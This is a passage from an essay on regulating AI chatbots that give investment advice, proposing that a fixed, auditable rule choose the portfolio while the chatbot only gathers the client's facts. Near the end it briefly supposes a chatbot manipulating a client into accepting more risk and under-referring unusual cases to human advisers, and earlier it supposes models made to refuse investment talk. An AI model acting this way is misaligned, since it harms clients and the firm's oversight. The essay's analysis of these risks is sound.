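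Providers could add disclaimers quickly and cheaply, but the FCA's targeted-support experiment suggests they are a weak remedy. A disclaimer about redress would not improve the advice either, but it might work better than other disclaimers because many people are wrong about redress and "you can't get compensation if this goes wrong" is short and concrete.

There is also a reasonable case against regulating the chatbots as advisers. A provider that was liable for every conversation about money might make its model refuse to discuss investments. Most adults don't pay for regulated advice, and many of them would then be left with social media as their source of guidance.

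### Letting a fixed rule choose the portfolio

A regulated firm could keep the conversation and take the decision away from the language model. Investment International quotes one reaction to the review that called for "auditable suitability logic", and a firm could provide it like this:

1. The chatbot talks to the client and fills in a short form with her savings, her monthly spending, any money she may need within five years, and the largest loss in pounds she could accept.
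2. She sees the completed form and corrects it.
3. A fixed rule, with no language model in it, turns the form into a portfolio.
4. The software reruns the rule with one answer changed at a time, and the chatbot puts the results into words.
5. The firm stores the form, the version of the rule and the result.

Suppose the rule keeps six months' spending in cash, plus anything the client may need within five years. It invests the rest, with 25%, 50% or 75% in shares depending on how large a loss the client will accept. On an ordinary form, Megan ticks "no" when asked whether she will need the money, because nothing is settled. The chatbot instead asks whether anything might change at home or at work. She mentions the separation, and they agree to record that she may need all £18,000, so the rule keeps all of it in cash.

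The chatbot can tell Megan, "If you didn't expect to need this money, we would have suggested putting £18,000 into a portfolio with 50% in shares." She, an inspector or an ombudsman can check this by running the rule. Because the software calculated the explanation, it is faithful as long as the chatbot copies the figures correctly, which another simple program can verify.

This arrangement can still translate a complicated life into the few facts that matter, which is the part of personalisation that forms do worst. But it loses any fact for which the rule has no field. The rule would ignore Megan's secure job and, unless the firm wrote a separate rule for it, her employer's pension offer. Ignoring the job would cost her little, but ignoring the pension offer would cost her much more.

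A rule that doesn't use information about whether a client's pay moves with the stock market would produce badly wrong advice for someone like the 55-year-old. The firm therefore has to choose carefully which facts about the client the rule uses, but the Swedish pension rule suggests that it may not need many.

The rule also depends on the form being accurate. If a chatbot records each of three facts correctly 70% of the time, as Takayanagi's did on average, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 34% of conversations. At the human expert's 85%, the figure would be 61%. Current models should do better, but the client's check in the second step is still essential, and it works only if she understands what she is checking. She can confirm "I may need £18,000 before 2031" much more reliably than "I prefer value shares".

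Even when a rule chooses the portfolio, the chatbot can influence the investor's answers. A cheerful chatbot could talk her into accepting a larger loss, and the rule would then give her a riskier portfolio. The firm could instead use fixed wording, outside the conversation, to ask how much loss she would accept. She might also ask the chatbot what it would do in her place, and any answer would be advice that no rule had checked. Instructions to the chatbot can make such answers rare, but probably can't eliminate them.

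A strong model might judge unusual cases better than any short rule, but it could help with those cases without setting the portfolio. If a client mentioned something that the intake form couldn't record, the chatbot could stop and refer them to a human adviser, with a note of what they had said. The firm would have to pay for the adviser, so it would have an incentive to make the chatbot refer fewer clients than it should. An auditor could test for this by giving the chatbot invented clients with unusual circumstances and counting how many it failed to refer.
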